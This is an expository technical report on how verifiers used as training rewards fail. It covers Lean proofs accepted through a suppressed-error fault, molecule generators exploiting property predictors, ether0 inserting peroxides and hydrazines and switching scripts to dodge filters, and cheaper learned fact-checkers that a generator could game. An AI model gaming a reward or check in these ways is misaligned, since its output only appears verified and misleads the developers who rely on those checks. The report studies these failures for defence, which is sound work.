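One of the proofs printed in the report is also suspicious. It concerns an n × n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. The task is to show that if a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab is at most n. The proof rewrites ab and n in another notation, then relies on a command that searches for useful lemmas to prove the inequality. No other step uses orthogonality, and the claim is false without it. In a 2 × 2 grid of 1s, a, b and n can all be 2, which makes ab 4.

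InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, had publicly questioned the Putnam proofs. He pointed to a discussion among Lean users, who suspected that the proofs contained a hidden gap.

A post on Lean Zulip traced the fault using three of the model's wrong solutions. Under certain conditions, the search command suppressed errors and warnings, so anyone looking only for error messages would have thought the proof had passed. Lean never added the theorem to its environment, the collection of results it has accepted, so the kernel had not certified a false theorem.

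The post also gives the fix, which is to check after each proof that the intended theorem is in the environment. More generally, a verifier should require positive evidence that a check passed, not just the absence of an error message. In a Lean Zulip thread from May 2025, Rute asked DeepSeek to recheck all its benchmark proofs and report any changes to its scores. He expected miniF2F to lose only about one solution. The effect on PutnamBench was unknown because DeepSeek had not yet released those proofs, but Rute noted that the technique the small model used most could trigger the fault. Some or all of the 13 extra solutions may therefore have been wrongly accepted.

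Auguste Poiroux wrote in another 2025 thread on Lean Zulip that developers had recently fixed similar faults in a program that passes proofs to Lean, though he doubted that DeepSeek had used the affected part.

A bug in the kernel itself would be more serious. 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* describes one that was found when someone used AI in a failed attempt to disprove a famous conjecture about sequences of numbers. According to this account, Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug in version 4.32.2. The site is anonymous and a weak source for this claim. Checking each proof with a second, independently written kernel would guard against a bug that only one of them has.

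### Undeclared assumptions

A proof can also pass because it assumes something the reader doesn't know about. Lean's placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof so that the rest of a file can compile. It has legitimate uses, such as when Ren and colleagues had a general-purpose model break hard theorems into steps, each ending in a placeholder, and a smaller model then tried to replace the placeholders with proofs. An author can also declare a new axiom, which could be the theorem to be proved.

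The fix is to list everything a theorem depends on and reject any axiom that isn't on an approved list. This requires the tool that lists the dependencies to work correctly. The Lean Zulip post about the search command mentions a related problem where Lean's command for listing axioms failed to report a placeholder.

*ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs, ran this kind of check on 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. It found no placeholders and no axioms beyond an approved set, which includes trust in Lean's compiler. This is good evidence against undeclared assumptions in those proofs, but the disputed Putnam proofs were not among them. A proof of a misformalised problem could also pass, since it needs no extra axioms. *ProofGate* therefore has separate checks for faulty statements, including one that looks for counterexamples and one that scores how well the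 formal and informal versions match.

### How much informal reasoning a checker can cover

A verifier can use a proof checker only on claims that it can formalise and prove. Ren and colleagues chose 15 of the 60 problems in four American high-school contests, leaving out geometry, combinatorics and counting because these can be awkward to express in Lean. They gave the prover the correct answer to each problem, and with up to 512 attempts it proved six. A verifier that accepted an answer only after finding a proof would have rejected the right answer to the other nine. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model working informally, had found the right answer to eight of the 15. Provers have improved since 2025, but a failed search for a proof still doesn't show that an answer is wrong.

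*Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) studied the translation step with simpler logic puzzles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro each translated puzzles into small logic programs, and a reasoning engine computed the answers. The researchers generated 300 puzzles with deliberately false premises and distracting facts, so a model could not rely on world knowledge.

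Translation errors can be sorted by how easy they are to detect. A syntax error stops the program from running, so there is no answer to mistake for a verified one. A shallow error of meaning, such as treating "cat" and "cats" as different things, can be repaired without the original text. With a deep error, such as a missing "not" or a reversed implication, the program still runs and its answer looks no different from a correct one.

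To find errors of meaning, McGinness and Baumgartner used a theorem prover to test whether each translated rule followed from the original puzzle. If a rule failed, the system tried reversing the implication or changing a "not", and kept a repair only if it passed the same test. They report that this significantly reduced these errors and made the answers more accurate. But the test relied on a trusted translation of the puzzle, produced with a grammar written by hand for these puzzles. Ordinary text has no such grammar, so a verifier would need another way to catch the same errors.

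### Writing a specification in two notations

One alternative is to translate the text several times and look for agreement. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tested this on specifications, which are formal descriptions of what a program should do. In one task, a program receives a list of numbers and returns the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, it should return 1, counting positions from 0. Qwen3.6-Flash attempted the specification 30 times. Eight attempts made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, including this one, and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version.

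Dai and colleagues tried to make such shared mistakes rarer by having the model write each specification in two notations. Their system cuts ten first attempts into fragments and uses these to make two sets of building blocks, one for each notation. Both sets can express all ten attempts, but the same formula has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each notation, and the system accepts one only if a solver, a program for logical problems, proves it equivalent to one in the other notation.

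The table averages results for three model settings on two sets of programming tasks. A wrong pair is two specifications that are both wrong.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs with the same meaning, one notation | 25.23% | 10.07% |
| Wrong pairs with the same meaning, two notations | 21.88% | 5.72% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, voting | 73.27% | 48.77% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, two notations | 29.81% | 8.76% |
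| Tasks with a correct specification among the first attempts | 39.17% | 12.97% |

The second notation reduced shared mistakes by 13 per cent on HumanEval+ and 43 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Suppose each specification is right 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other, so that a verifier relying on one specification would be misled 60 per cent of the time. With HumanEval+'s figures, 36 per cent of agreeing pairs would be wrong if both specifications used the same notation, and 33 per cent if they used different ones. With LiveCodeBench's figures, the shares would be 18 and 11 per cent. Most of the benefit in this example comes from requiring two specifications to agree, rather than from using a second notation.

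The measured gains were larger. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 50 and 81 per cent of the specifications accepted with two notations were correct, compared with 28 to 70 per cent for voting. Dai and colleagues counted a specification as correct if it passed their tests, which included rejecting the output of deliberately or naturally faulty programs. The two-notation system also accepted specifications for far fewer tasks, so some of its advantage may come from leaving out the hard ones. The share of correct specifications fell by 15 per cent in relative terms when Dai and colleagues built each notation from a random half of the first attempts, without requiring different structures.

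The two notations are shorthand for the same underlying logic, and the same model writes in both, so a misunderstanding shared by all ten first attempts can easily appear in both. In 38.9 per cent of its 216 failures, the system accepted a wrong specification, mostly on tasks where none of the first attempts was correct. In the rest, it accepted nothing, sometimes because the solver ran out of time.

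Disagreement between specifications can also show a person exactly which question to settle. One task asks whether any rotation of a word appears inside another word, but doesn't define the result when the word to be rotated is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one notation required "false" for this case, while all ten in the other required "true".

These were programming tasks, so the results apply to mathematical or scientific claims only by analogy. Two formalisations of a theorem about abstract objects may be much harder to compare, because proving them equivalent can be a research problem.

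### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Three mathematics releases by OpenAI in 2026 show how formal proofs change what reviewers have to check. In February, the company published attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

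In August, OpenAI released ten more results, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry" placeholders and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. The absence of placeholders rules out one kind of gap, but a proof could still rely on an added axiom, or the formal theorem could differ from the one in the manuscript. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

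The October release was much larger and only partly formalised. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs and more to follow. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain issues, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

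To review a manuscript without a formal proof, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument, since a single wrong step may invalidate it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that reviewing a major result this way can take months or years. With a Lean proof, the kernel checks the steps, but the reviewer still has to confirm that the theorem was accepted, inspect its axioms and compare the formal statement with the claim. That comparison can be hard in research mathematics, where one line may depend on many definitions. If a model wrote both the manuscript and the formal statement, it may have misunderstood a definition in the same way in both, and the kernel would not detect the mistake.

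## Experiments that optimise against scientific simulators and property predictors

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs however many attempts a model makes. But a property predictor makes some errors on every kind of molecule, so a generator that tries enough designs will find some that the predictor rates too highly. Chemists had this problem with molecule-designing programs before anyone trained language models on the same kind of reward.

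### How a prediction becomes a reward

The generator writes a molecule, usually in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as text (ethanol is CCO). A program checks that the string describes a possible molecule, then a simulator or predictor estimates the target property. The estimate can serve as the reward directly, or the program can compare it with a threshold and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.

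Searching for molecules with high predicted values finds both good molecules and overestimated ones. Overestimated molecules are most common where the predictor is least reliable. Suppose the true values of 2,000 candidates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the candidates resemble the molecules the predictor learned from, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are unlike anything it learned from, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. If the true values and errors are independent and normally distributed around 0, the top-scoring candidate in the familiar group has an average predicted value of 3.6 and an average true value of 2.9. In the unfamiliar group, the averages are 7.2 and 1.4.

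| Candidates | Highest predicted value | True value of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The search picks the unfamiliar molecule, which is predicted to be twice as good as the familiar one but is actually half as good. The predictor in this example is unbiased, with errors that are too low as often as too high, but the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidates.

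### Long carbon chains

A reward can also fail when its predictions are roughly right. "Penalised logP" was for years a standard target for programs that design molecules. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of a compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, divided by its concentration in water, so a high value means the compound dissolves better in oil than in water. Drug designers care about it because a drug has to cross fatty cell membranes and still dissolve in blood. The penalised version subtracts penalties for molecules that look hard to make and for rings of more than six atoms.

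A common program estimates logP by adding up a contribution from each atom. Each extra link in a saturated carbon chain (one carbon and two hydrogens) adds about 0.39, so a plain chain has a estimated logP of about 4.1 with 10 carbons, 8.0 with 20 and 15.9 with 40. The penalties barely grow, because the chain has no rings and nothing that looks hard to make. A program that maximises the score can therefore keep adding carbon, and the resulting molecules are in effect wax.

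A more accurate predictor would not help much, because long chains really do dissolve better in oil than in water. The problem is the target, which has no upper limit and does not account for whether the compound dissolves in blood. Asking for a logP within a range would remove the incentive to keep lengthening the chain.

### One predictor to optimise and two to check

To find out how often a search exploits errors in the predictor itself, Renz and colleagues (2019) devised a control experiment in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe it in detail and reproduce it. It used three public datasets of molecules that chemists had tested against a protein, each molecule labelled active or inactive. Renz and colleagues split each dataset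 at random into halves with equal proportions of active molecules, then trained three predictors:

- the optimised predictor, trained on the first half, whose score the search tries to raise
- the model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed
- the data control, trained on the second half

All three are random forests, collections of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score is the share of trees that classify it as active. Only the optimised predictor guides the search, and the other two score the same molecules as the search proceeds. The scores below are invented to illustrate how to read the results.

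| Optimised predictor | Model control | Data control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A quirk of one trained model |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | A pattern peculiar to the first half of the data |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | A real sign of activity, or a fault in both halves |

With three search algorithms, the optimised score rose while the control scores levelled off well below it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases of the model and the data, and suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. Using control scores leaves each predictor with only half the training data. The dataset for EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, has 842 molecules, of which only 40 are active, so each predictor would learn from about 20 active ones.

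### A gap that existed before the search

Langevin and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the three predictors agreed on ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, added close chemical variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and compared the predictors' scores without running any search. Among the molecules with the highest optimised scores, the data control's scores differed from the optimised scores by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimised predictor and below 0.2 with the data control. A search would therefore show a large gap even if it stayed among ordinary molecules and did not exploit the optimised predictor.

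They then used the held-out molecules to estimate the control scores expected at each optimised score, and compared these with the control scores observed during the search. The observed scores did not fall below the expected range. Langevin and colleagues conclude that the initial disagreement could explain the whole gap, but that this doesn't rule out exploitation. Few held-out molecules are at the very top of the scale, so they give little guidance there. If a search on EGFR reaches scores far above 0.6, there are no held-out molecules to compare its results with.

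Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start. One used 464 molecules tested against another protein, ALDH1. The other used one of the original datasets but changed the forests. Heidenreich's *Reinterpreting Goal-Directed Generation Failures as QSAR Model Issues* reports that the number of trees was doubled to 200 and that each branch had to end with at least three molecules, which makes it harder for the forests to memorise single molecules. The searches also started from held-out molecules. The optimised and control scores no longer diverged much.

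The initial gap and the gap during a search have a similar cause, since picking the top-scoring molecules from a fixed list also favours those whose scores are too high. The dispute is about whether the search makes this worse. The initial gap is already a serious problem for someone who wants to use the predictor as a reward, and it is easy to measure before training. The tasks in which the gap disappeared show only that three predictors trained on related data can agree about new molecules, not that the molecules work.

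Later work hasn't settled who was right. *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) supports Renz and colleagues. It says that molecules from such programs often prove inactive when chemists make and test them, and attributes this mostly to over-optimising predicted scores while the real scores stagnate or fall. *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* (2025) still describes the evaluation of generated molecules as relatively under-investigated, with individual practitioners left to make the choices. Language models have brought new exploits, some of which don't depend on prediction errors.

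### ether0 and its chemical shortcuts

FutureHouse, a research organisation, trained ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, on 640,730 chemistry problems whose answers are all molecules or reactions. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) lists the verifier for each of the 18 kinds of task. The verifiers fall into three groups.

| What decides the reward | Example | Share of problems |
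|---|---|---|
| A program, sometimes with a known answer | Propose a molecule with a given formula | About 68% |
| A learned predictor | Make a given molecule more soluble | About 29% |
| A multiple-choice key based on measurements | Pick the molecule that smells of something | About 2.5% |

In most of the training, the reward is the product of a format score and an accuracy score, each 1 or 0. For the solubility task, an answer counts as accurate only if a predictor called KDESol estimates that the edit changed solubility by the requested amount, for example tenfold. The task may also require the new molecule to resemble the old one. Overshooting the target brings no extra reward, which limits the kind of drift that produces ever-longer carbon chains.

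The second learned predictor checks proposed syntheses. ether0 names starting materials, a program looks them up in a catalogue of purchasable chemicals, and a neural network, the Molecular Transformer, predicts what they would produce. The proposal passes if the prediction matches the target. On ether0's test of reaction prediction, the Molecular Transformer was right 64.1 per cent of the time and ether0 70 per cent. The proposed syntheses are probably easier to predict than the test reactions, because the team built the target molecules from standard reaction types. But when the Molecular Transformer is wrong, a reaction that would fail in the laboratory can earn the full reward.

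Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that took chemical shortcuts. When a problem called for a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, which contain two bonded oxygens and tend to be unstable. To raise solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogens and are often toxic. The team tried to screen out implausible molecules with handwritten rules, learned models and a standard score for drug-likeness, but all of them proved exploitable. Neither shortcut requires a wrong prediction. A peroxide does contain two oxygens, and a hydrazine group may help a molecule dissolve, so a molecule containing one might also pass a laboratory solubility test.

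The check that worked compares each proposal with molecules that chemists have made. A program splits the proposed molecule into its rings and into small fragments, each made up of an atom and everything within two bonds of it. The answer fails if any ring or fragment is missing from the source data. Narayanan and colleagues call this check essential, and it rejected many answers during training.

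The fragments are so small that the check cannot limit the length of carbon chains. Heptane, a chain of seven carbons, contains every fragment found in a chain of a hundred, so a single fatty molecule in the source data lets a chain of any length pass. Nitro groups, which the model used far too often, also pass because they are common in real chemistry. The team therefore listed features to discourage, including nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and saturated chains of seven or more carbons. It removed answers with these features from the data used to merge several specialist models into one. It had to skip this filter for one task, completing a partly written molecule, because too few answers passed.

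In the last 50 of the final 434 training steps, right answers without the listed features earned a bonus of 1. Narayanan and colleagues wanted to reduce these features without penalising right answers that contain them, but GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. For example, if a group has one wrong answer, one right answer containing a nitro group and two right answers without any listed feature, the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 2. The right answer with the nitro group gets an advantage of −0.30, so training discourages it.

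Such lists cover only what somebody has noticed. In a related episode, the model's written reasoning drifted into other languages during training. After the team filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters, the model began using Cyrillic ones.

The final model beat general-purpose language models and chemistry-specific ones on every kind of open-ended task. This is good evidence of skill on the tasks that programs can check. The evidence on solubility is weaker because KDESol supplied both the training reward and the test score. The source molecules came from experiments, but nobody had measured the solubility of the model's edited versions. A second solubility predictor, trained on other measurements, could rescore the edits in the way Renz and colleagues proposed.

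In *ether0*, FutureHouse's announcement of the model, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) mention a task that the model began learning without worked examples. Accuracy stayed at zero for about 100 training steps, until the model got some answers right by chance and began to improve. A model can start exploiting a loophole in a verifier in the same way, after a single lucky success.

### Docking against predicted proteins

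KDESol estimates a property of the molecule alone, while docking also involves the protein that a drug is meant to act on. A docking program tries positions of the molecule in a pocket on the protein's surface and estimates how tightly it would bind. *MOLRGEN* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, 2026) uses docking scores for about 4,500 proteins, combined with 12 simpler properties such as logP, as a training reward for language models.

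Each prompt sets one to three targets. The program scales every result to between 0 and 1, and the reward is their geometric mean. A molecule that scores 0.9 for docking and 0.1 for ease of synthesis gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A single zero makes the reward zero. This penalty for neglecting one target requires at least two targets, and 29 per cent of the generation prompts have only one. Formont and colleagues also limited the carbon-chain problem by setting the highest possible value as the goal in only a tenth of the logP targets and a low value in most.

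A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained with GRPO for 200 steps and tested on proteins not used in training. The table shows the average reward of its best molecules, counting repeats as zero.

| Model | Single attempt | Ten best of 100 attempts | 25 best of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained on this reward | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ChemDFM-R, a chemistry model | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
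| MiniMax-M2, a general model | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ether0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The trained model usually found a high-scoring molecule at the first attempt, then wrote almost the same one every time. A score of 0.16 for the ten best is what two or three good molecules and seven or eight scoring zero would produce. Docking errors matter more when there are so few distinct molecules. Suppose each high-scoring molecule has a 30 per cent chance of actually binding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one binds is 97 per cent with ten different molecules, but only 51 per cent with two.

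Formont and colleagues also report training a larger model, with 128 billion parameters of which 6 billion are active at a time. They did three training runs, with groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt. The average reward rose in all three, and rose most with groups of 16, although that run also used the most computing.

Many of the proteins come from a dataset built on the predictions of Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of a protein with a molecule bound to it. Some have no experimentally determined structure, so any error in the predicted shape carries through to the pocket, the docking score and the reward. Formont and colleagues compared their pockets with those found by a separate program, fpocket, and most overlapped substantially. But fpocket used the same structures, so the comparison could check where the pocket lies in a predicted structure but not whether the real protein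 has that shape.

Formont and colleagues acknowledge that docking scores are imperfect substitutes for measured binding. *Assigning Confidence to Molecular Property Prediction* (Nigam, Pollice and colleagues, 2021) reports that docking programs find roughly the right position for a molecule 70 to 80 per cent of the time. They correctly rank a weak, a moderate and a strong binder almost 60 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Their estimates of binding strength are typically off by 1.5 to 2 units on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 30 to 100. These figures are five years old and describe molecules that nobody had optimised to score well.

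### Penalties for disagreement

One defence is to train several predictors, called an ensemble, and mark down molecules on which they disagree. The reward becomes

R = mean − k × standard deviation,

where k sets how cautious the reward is. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates, the penalty works if the spread of the ensemble's predictions matches the size of the real errors, 0.5 and 2. The right-hand columns show what happens if the spread is only half as large as the errors.

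| k | Familiar, accurate spread | Unfamiliar, accurate spread | Familiar, half the spread | Unfamiliar, half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

If the ensemble's spread is accurate, the search switches to the better, familiar molecule once k exceeds 2.4. If the ensemble reports only half that spread, k has to exceed 4.8. A developer who doesn't know how far the ensemble understates its errors therefore can't tell how large k needs to be. Nigam and colleagues warn that ensembles' uncertainty estimates are often biased and poorly calibrated.

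The spread is too small when the ensemble members make the same mistake. Developers usually train the members with different random seeds or on different samples of one dataset. This exposes mistakes that depend on the seed or the sample, but a gap or bias in the whole dataset affects every member. AqSolDB, a standard collection of about 10,000 measured solubilities, contains mostly organic molecules that dissolve fairly well. Ten predictors trained on it may all predict that Odile Verstraeck's dye is soluble, because the dataset contains few similar molecules that are insoluble.

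Nigam and colleagues describe a stronger example from DUD-E, a dataset that mixes molecules that bind to particular proteins with decoys that supposedly don't. Models trained on the molecule alone did as well as models trained on the molecule and the protein together, although binding depends on both. The models had apparently learned how the decoys differ from the real binders as a group. Two such models could make the same confident prediction about a new molecule without either using information about the protein.

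The random forests in the Renz experiment were ensembles too. If a share p of the trees votes "active", the standard deviation of their votes is √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as p rises from one half to one. A penalty for disagreement therefore leaves the ranking unchanged among molecules that most of the trees call active. On EGFR, Langevin and colleagues found molecules called active by more than half of the trees trained on one half of the data, but by fewer than a fifth of those trained on the other half. The problem appeared only when trees trained on different data were compared. KDESol is also an ensemble, of neural networks, but the reward that Narayanan and colleagues describe uses its solubility estimate without penalising disagreement.

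Conformal prediction gives a range with each estimate, and at a confidence level of 90 per cent, at most a tenth of the true values should lie outside their ranges. The guarantee assumes that new molecules are drawn in the same way as those used to set the ranges, and a search breaks this assumption by selecting for high scores. Among 100,000 candidates, up to 10,000 may have true values outside their ranges, and the search is likely to return those whose estimates are too high.

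### Staying close to known molecules

Another defence is to reject designs that differ too much from the training data. Chemists call the region where a predictor is reliable its applicability domain. A common test measures how far a molecule's numerical description lies from the average of the training molecules. In the familiar-or-unfamiliar example, a perfect test would remove the unfamiliar group, leaving the candidate with a true value of 2.9.

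ether0's check of rings and fragments provides the most practical evidence here, since the team found nothing else that kept the molecules plausible. But it was there to catch strange molecules, and passing it doesn't show that KDESol is accurate for the molecule as a whole. Familiar parts can combine into an unfamiliar molecule. Langevin and colleagues' corrected tasks also kept the search closer to known chemistry by starting it from held-out molecules, but they changed the predictors or data at the same time, so the results don't show how much the starting point helped.

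A generator can also easily stay close to known molecules without designing anything useful. Renz and colleagues built a deliberately trivial generator, AddCarbon, which inserts a carbon atom into a known molecule. It scored almost perfectly on widely used tests of whether generated molecules resemble a reference set, as Heidenreich recounts in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*. Conversely, a strict limit on distance from known molecules rejects good molecules of a new kind, which may be what the designers were looking for.

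### Costlier simulation and laboratory measurement

A developer can train against a predictor that takes little compute, then check the best candidates with a better simulation. For binding, the usual choice is free energy perturbation, which simulates the movement of every atom while gradually changing one molecule into another, or making it vanish. Nigam and colleagues report errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole for the best such methods. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted binding strength by a factor of about five, compared with 30 to 100 for docking.

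The better simulation can only find a good molecule if the shortlist contains one, which is less likely if training has collapsed onto one or two designs. It may also share errors with docking. Both methods start from a structure of the protein, so if they use the same wrong prediction from Boltz-1, both will evaluate a pocket that doesn't exist. Both also calculate energies with simplified formulas for the forces between atoms. Repeating a simulation shows how much its result varies by chance, but it doesn't reveal errors in these formulas because every run uses them.

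Laboratory measurement avoids these shared assumptions. Narayanan and colleagues used it for properties such as toxicity and scent, where they judged that no accurate predictor existed. They could reward only answers that someone had already measured, so they made these tasks multiple-choice questions in which the model chose among existing molecules. This meant the model could not earn reward by inventing structures with inflated scores. However, there were far fewer of these problems, and ether0's lead over other models was smaller. Without a worked example in the prompt, ether0 scored 50.1 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 52.2 per cent.

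Measurements also contain errors. Langevin and colleagues list molecules that are labelled active against one of Renz's three proteins but whose activity is doubtful. A control predictor trained on another part of the same records may reproduce such errors, but testing the final candidates in a new experiment can expose them.

If a laboratory can test new designs during the project, it can make sense to reward disagreement instead of penalising it. Nigam and colleagues cite work by Thiede and others that rewarded a generator for proposing molecules about which the predictor was uncertain. Such molecules are poor candidates to accept on the prediction alone, but measuring them and adding the results to the training data can correct the predictor where it is least certain.

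## Experiments in replacing tool-grounded verifiers with cheap learned ones

A property predictor replaces a laboratory measurement that would cost too much to repeat for every design. Developers can replace an expensive search-based fact-checker in the same way, by distilling it into a smaller, cheaper model. They have the fact-checker (the "teacher") label the generator's outputs, train the smaller model (the "student") to reproduce those labels, and use the student to compute the reward.

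How much a student model saves depends on its input. Some students still receive the evidence, so they replace only the model that reads it. Others receive only the answer, or a language model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes the answer. These students also remove the need for the search, but they have to rely on learned knowledge, as a closed-book judge does.

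Suppose the generator claims that Odile Verstraeck, an obscure chemist, was born in Ghent, but the museum page gives Bruges. A student that receives the page can detect the error. A student without it may instead have learned from its labels that the generator usually gets the birthplaces of obscure chemists wrong. It would then score "Ghent" and "Bruges" equally low, which could teach the generator to leave birthplaces out but not to get them right.

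### Students that still read the evidence

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a sentence. They had few real outputs to label, so GPT-4 wrote most of the new training examples. For each fact in a human-written claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then wrote a document that included all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a document that no longer supported the claim. The team added examples from an older dataset, bringing the total to 35,000.

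On LLM-AggreFact, whose labels come from people, the student reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7 per cent, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the student and $107 with GPT-4. Their scores differed more on some of the ten datasets. The student was 8.2 points behind GPT-4 on one and 7.0 points ahead on another, so a developer who swapped one for the other would get a verifier with different weak spots.

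*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do in one pass the work of VeriScore, which makes about 60 model and search calls for a typical answer. The new model takes the whole answer, with search results for each sentence, and lists the claims with a verdict on each. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up, although its average times, 104 seconds before and 23 after, imply about 4.5. Search fees fell only from 1.7 to 1.1 cents per answer, and searching now takes up most of the time. The paper still considers the model poorly suited to reinforcement learning, though Meta managed to train a model with a parallel version of VeriScore itself.

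The student reproduced 66 per cent of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave 17.6 per cent a different verdict and missed 15 per cent. They therefore agreed on 79 per cent of the claims that both extracted. A student that accepted every claim would have agreed on about 59 per cent. Their scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80, which looks better partly because opposite mistakes within an answer cancel out.

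The paper's first author also compared 401 of the student's verdicts with the evidence and judged 8.5 per cent of them wrong. About three-quarters of these mistakes were false acceptances, often because the evidence concerned a similar person or a different period. If 41 per cent of the claims were unsupported, as in the full test set, the student accepted about 16 per cent of those. This check covers only how the student read its evidence. Its disagreements with VeriScore may also arise because VeriScore searches for each claim separately and so may see different evidence.

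Agreement with a teacher is also a poor measure of accuracy when the teacher makes mistakes. If the teacher is wrong on 8 per cent of claims and the student disagrees with it on 5 per cent, the student's error rate can be anywhere from 3 per cent, if every disagreement corrects a mistake, to 13 per cent, if every disagreement adds one.

The student left out claims in 6 of the 21 answers examined, and in three of those it listed claims only from the last few sentences. A generator trained against the student could exploit this by putting its errors early, though three answers are too few to establish a pattern. Rajendhran and colleagues also tried a faster student that read the same evidence but returned only a score. They abandoned it because its accuracy was 75 per cent on the training data but only 45 per cent on the test data.

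### A reward read from activations

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, removed the evidence altogether. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or withdraw its own false claims.

Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer and looked them up on the web in batches of ten. It checked every claim twice, and the team treated those with differing verdicts as undecided. Repeating the check removes random errors, but mistakes Gemini makes both times remain in the labels. Of nearly five million claims, Gemini marked 65 per cent as supported and 23 per cent as unsupported.

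Gemma then chose whether to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim. Gemini, again using web search, graded about 659,000 of the corrections and retractions. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the detail that was wrong.

The students are four probes, small networks that read Gemma's activations and receive no search results. One probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two estimate the probability that Gemini would approve a correction or a retraction.

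During training, Gemma writes answers, and the system flags claims it estimates are at least 70% likely to be false. Gemma then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes these responses, and the probes score them from the copy's activations. The model being trained therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, although it could still learn to use wording that the probes score too highly.

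The frozen copy also rates the responses for readability and detail. An unreadable response gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. Otherwise, a correction gets the probe's estimate p, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95, or at most 0.65 if it fails a stricter test of detail. A retraction gets

R = 0.65 × (p − λ),

with p − λ limited to the same range. The value of λ rises when retractions make up more than 40 per cent of the responses and falls when they make up less. With λ at 0.1 and p at 0.9, a retraction earns 0.52 and a fully detailed correction earns 0.9.

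### What the probes cost and what they achieved

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost 3.5 cents for each of 32,768 responses per step, or $344,064 in total, about 90 times as much. That estimate excludes Gemini's other fees, but the comparison also excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Checking five million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million calls, and grading the responses took another 659,000. If each call involved one search at the same price, the labels cost about $58,000. With that included, Gemini's searches would have cost five to six times as much as a first run with probes. Later runs could reuse the labels.

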